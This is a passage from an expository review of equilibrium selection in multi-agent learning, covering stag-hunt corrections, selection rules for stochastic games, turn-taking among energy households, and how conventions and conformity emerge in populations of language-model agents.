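Policy gradient still reached stag from only 27.2% of starting points when it took steps of the same average size as early Meta-MAPG, so larger steps were not the cause. Strengthening the correction to $\lambda = 5$ raised the share of starting points that led to stag to 62.8%.

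The peer term helps only if it points the right way. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the correction at the target equilibrium. The condition is

$$\mu_M = -\lambda_{\max}\!\left(\frac{J+J^{\top}}{2}\right) > 0,$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. This means that as the agents move away from the target in any direction, the change in the correction pushes them back. Shcherbinin and colleagues proved that a small correction of this kind enlarges the region around the equilibrium in which they can guarantee convergence. If agents are more likely to start in the larger region, they are more likely to reach the target.

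The experiments fit this explanation without fully testing it. Shcherbinin and colleagues measured the direction of the first correction rather than $\mu_M$. The correction generally pointed towards stag, with an average cosine of 0.83, where 1 would mean exactly towards it. With the correction, 72 more starting points on the grid led to stag, and none stopped doing so. But most of those 72 points lay along the separatrix, and the theorem concerns a region close to the equilibrium, so it doesn't directly explain why their outcomes changed.

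A permanent correction also moves the resting point slightly away from the original equilibrium. Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose removing the correction once the agents have entered the desired basin. In the stag hunt, removing it made no clear difference to the share of runs that succeeded, which was 42.5% with removal and 41.3% with a constant correction.

Results with neural networks were weak. In a version of the cooking game Overcooked, 25 runs with the peer term alone had an average return of 4.77, compared with 3.10 for a standard method. However, one run scored 117, and the other 24 averaged about 0.1. All agents used the same method, so these experiments don't show what happens when only one side anticipates the other.

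### Carrying a selection rule into changing situations

The rules for selecting equilibria under rare mistakes apply to agents who repeat one game. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) shows how to use them in stochastic games, where the situation, or state, changes with the agents' actions. The method requires a fixed number of stages.

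Their agents have two components. A critic estimates the total payoff from each combination of actions, including later stages:

$$Q_{i,h}(s,a) = r_{i,h}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{i,h+1}(s').$$

Here $r_{i,h}$ is agent $i$'s immediate payoff at stage $h$ when the agents take joint action $a$ in state $s$. $P_h$ is the probability of moving to state $s'$, and $V_{i,h+1}$ is the average value of continuing from there. An actor then uses these totals as the payoff table of an ordinary game and applies a selection rule to it.

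The proof works backwards from the last stage. No stage follows it, so its payoff table is fixed and the existing theorems apply. As behaviour in that stage settles into its long-run pattern, the average value of reaching it converges. The payoff table for the previous stage therefore converges too, and Zhang and colleagues proved that a converging table has the same long-run effect as one fixed at its limit. The same argument then applies to each earlier stage.

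In a two-stage stag hunt, two players each get 3.75 if they hunt stag in both stages and 1 if they both hunt hare. Theory predicts that players using logit choice with fading noise will settle on hare, the risk-dominant outcome. Zhang and colleagues compared this with a rule by Marden and others in which each agent has a mood. A content agent nearly always repeats its action, and a discontented one acts at random. After anyone changes action, each agent becomes content with probability $\varepsilon^{1-r}$, where $r$ is its reward scaled from 0 to 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this probability is 79% for a reward of 0.9 but only 16% for a reward of 0.2. Agents therefore stay longest with the actions that give the highest total payoff, here stag.

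In 100 simulated runs of 10,000 updates, each rule moved play towards the predicted equilibrium. The payoffs were the same under both rules, so the difference in outcome came from the learning rule, as it came from attitudes to risk in the earlier models. The prediction relies on two demanding assumptions, that each agent sees the others' actions and that the conditions of the original theorem hold in every state. The theorem also gives no estimate of how long selection takes.

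### Households that share an electricity supply

In a repeated game, agents can benefit from patience as well as from a suitable learning rule. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies households that can let software schedule their appliances. Electricity costs more when everyone uses it at once, but running an appliance outside its preferred time is inconvenient. This table lists costs, so lower is better.

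| | Preferred time | Away |
|---|---|---|
| **Preferred time** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 + p |
| **Away** | 1 + p, 0 | 2 + p, 2 + p |

When the inconvenience $p$ is between 0 and 1, the only equilibrium of a single round is for both households to use their preferred time, although the total cost would be lower if one moved. If the game repeats, they can take turns. Perera and colleagues consider three strategies: always use the preferred time, start at the preferred time and then copy the other household's last choice, or start away from the preferred time and then copy. The households take turns when one uses the second strategy and the other uses the third.

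Turn-taking is an equilibrium only if $p < \delta$, where $\delta$ (patience) is the weight on the next round relative to the current one. Patience also affects how easily learning finds this equilibrium, because someone has to move first. Suppose the households in the other population all start at their preferred time, and some then copy. The payoffs imply that starting away from one's own preferred time is worthwhile only if the share of copiers exceeds the value in the last column below, where $p = 0.5$. Costs are discounted averages per round.

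| Patience $\delta$ | Cost to the household that moves first | Cost to its partner | Share of copiers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 97% |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 10% |

Perera and colleagues followed replicator dynamics for two populations from 1,000 random starts at each level of patience. At a patience level of 0.51, most starts led to both populations always using their preferred time. At 0.95, more led to turn-taking. These runs solve the replicator equation, so they show what it implies but don't test whether learning agents behave that way.

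Software agents can change the outcome by learning from a modified reward. Perera and colleagues added a large bonus for cooperating at a personal cost when both the agent's own costs and those of the rest of the population were below average. When both populations received this bonus, even those with a patience of 0.51 converged to turn-taking. The bonus lowers the required share of copiers from 97% to about 0.5%, by the same calculation as in the table.

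Separate simulations with reinforcement learners gave some support to this result. When two agents had one appliance each, they learned to take turns if they received the bonus. When each had two appliances, the game had a good and a bad equilibrium, and the bonus led the agents to the good one more often.

Perera and colleagues then gave the bonus to only one of the two populations. Both populations had lower costs than without any bonus, but at low patience the non-adopters gained more, because the adopters were more likely to start away. In the table, with patience of 0.51, the household that moves first reduces its cost by less than 1%, while its partner's cost falls by almost half. The "human" population was another set of replicator equations, so the study doesn't show how real households would respond.

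### Conventions among language models

Language models bring habits from their training to a game, and researchers cannot write down the models' learning rule in advance. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studies groups of agents, usually 24, playing a naming game. In each round, two random agents each chose a name from a list. They gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt contained its last five interactions but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

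Each group consisted of copies of one model: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ten possible names, groups of every model agreed on one, usually within about 15 rounds per agent. A simple model of the naming game predicted the rise in successful matches well. It also predicted that, without individual bias, every name would be equally likely to win, but some names won much more often than others.

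The bias could appear even when individual agents had none, so testing agents only before they interacted could miss it. When Llama 3.1 agents chose between Q and M, their first choices were almost evenly split. They then nearly always repeated the name if they had matched their partner and switched if they had not. After two failures, an agent that had tried M and then Q chose M 85% of the time, but one that had tried Q and then M chose Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, M's overall share was 56%, and later interactions reinforced its lead.

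Flint Ashery and colleagues also added committed agents, which always used the name that the group had rejected. The share needed to overturn a convention ranged from about 2%, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67%. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their weaker convention without any committed agents. Estimates from earlier models ranged from 10% to 40%, and an experiment with people had supported 25%. Flint Ashery and colleagues attribute the wide range in their results to the stronger convention having a larger and deeper basin of attraction. That is a reasonable description, but they gave it after seeing the results. For most models, they counted only changes within 30 rounds, so smaller minorities might succeed with more time.

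A critique argued that data leakage could explain the same behaviour, since the models might be repeating what they had seen in training. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that individually unbiased agents developed a collective bias and that committed minorities overturned conventions. These findings are harder to explain as recall of the naming game, though the models' uneven responses to Q and M presumably still come from training.

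### Predicting the convention from individual choices

A follow-up study made a real prediction possible. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, measured how likely a model was to choose each of two words in every possible memory state. With five remembered interactions there are 1,365 such states. If $x_k$ is the share of agents in state $k$, a very large group follows

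$$\dot x_k = -x_k + \sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j\,P_k(i,j),$$

where $P_k(i,j)$ is the probability that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after meeting one in state $j$. These probabilities come from the individual measurements, so nothing in the equation has to be fitted to the group's behaviour.

For most combinations of model and word pair, the equation has one or two stable conventions. In either case, large groups that reached agreement always chose the same word. When both conventions are stable, this happens because every run starts with empty memories, and so in the same basin of attraction. In a small group, chance events early in the run can move the agents into the other basin. For one word pair, the probability that GPT-4o agents agreed on the favoured word rose from 63% to 100% as the group grew. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about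 10,000. Some large Llama groups never agreed because, according to the equation, neither convention was stable for one of the word pairs.

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) argues that above this size the shared word should not count as a norm, because every run of the experiment produces the same one. The other convention may still be stable, so a group that started with it could keep it. Getting the same outcome in every run is therefore not evidence that a game has only one equilibrium.

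### Conformity without a payoff table

Language models can follow a majority even when nobody rewards them for agreement. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, told agents what everyone else in their group thought and asked which of two opinions they supported. The agents had no memory and no incentive to match. Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, the probability of choosing the first opinion nearly always fitted

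$$P(m) = \tfrac12\big\{1+\tanh[\beta(m+h)]\big\},$$

where $m$ is the first opinion's share minus the second's, $\beta$ is the strength of conformity and $h$ is the model's bias. This is logit choice for an agent whose advantage from the first opinion is $m+h$, with an exploration rate of $1/(2\beta)$. There are no real payoffs here, so the formula describes behaviour and doesn't show that the models maximise anything.

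Once De Marzo and colleagues had fitted the two parameters, they could predict what groups would do. A group can stay at the opinion it is biased against if $\beta$ is above 1 and the size of the bias is below

$$h_c = \sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}-\tfrac1\beta\,\operatorname{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac1\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 2$, the limit is about 0.27. If the bias towards the first opinion is 0.2, a large group will settle at 6% support for that opinion if it starts below about 28%, and will reach about 99% if it starts above that. De Marzo and colleagues tested the limit with 20 opinion pairs per model, starting each group of agents close to agreement on the opinion it was biased against. For most pairs, the limit correctly indicated whether groups stayed there or returned to the opinion they were biased towards.

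They also added agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. In one example with Gemma 3, adding 35 stubborn agents to a group of 50 changed the majority opinion, and the change lasted after they left. This resembles the hysteresis that temporary exploration produced in Q-learning. De Marzo and colleagues write that small numbers of adversarial agents are enough to cause such a change, but 35 agents would make up 41% of the enlarged group. With a different pair of opinions and a stronger bias, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The fitted equation predicted the tipping points fairly well across models.

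Each language-model group in these experiments used copies of a single model, apart from any committed or stubborn agents. Mixing models could change the result, because different models can favour different outcomes. For example, when choosing between "her" and "his", Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his", although their agents had nearly identical preferences before interacting.

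De Marzo and colleagues' formula gives a prediction for mixed groups that they did not test experimentally. Suppose two models each make up half of a large group, $\beta$ is 2 for both, and their biases are equal but opposite. If the biases are 0.5 and −0.5, the group stays divided, with 88% of each model's agents supporting that model's favourite. If they are 0.4 and −0.4, the division is unstable, and the starting point determines which model's favourite wins. About 99% of that model's agents then support it, along with 86% of the other model's agents. Both sizes of bias exceed the limit of 0.27, so a group made up of only one of these models would always return to that model's favourite.
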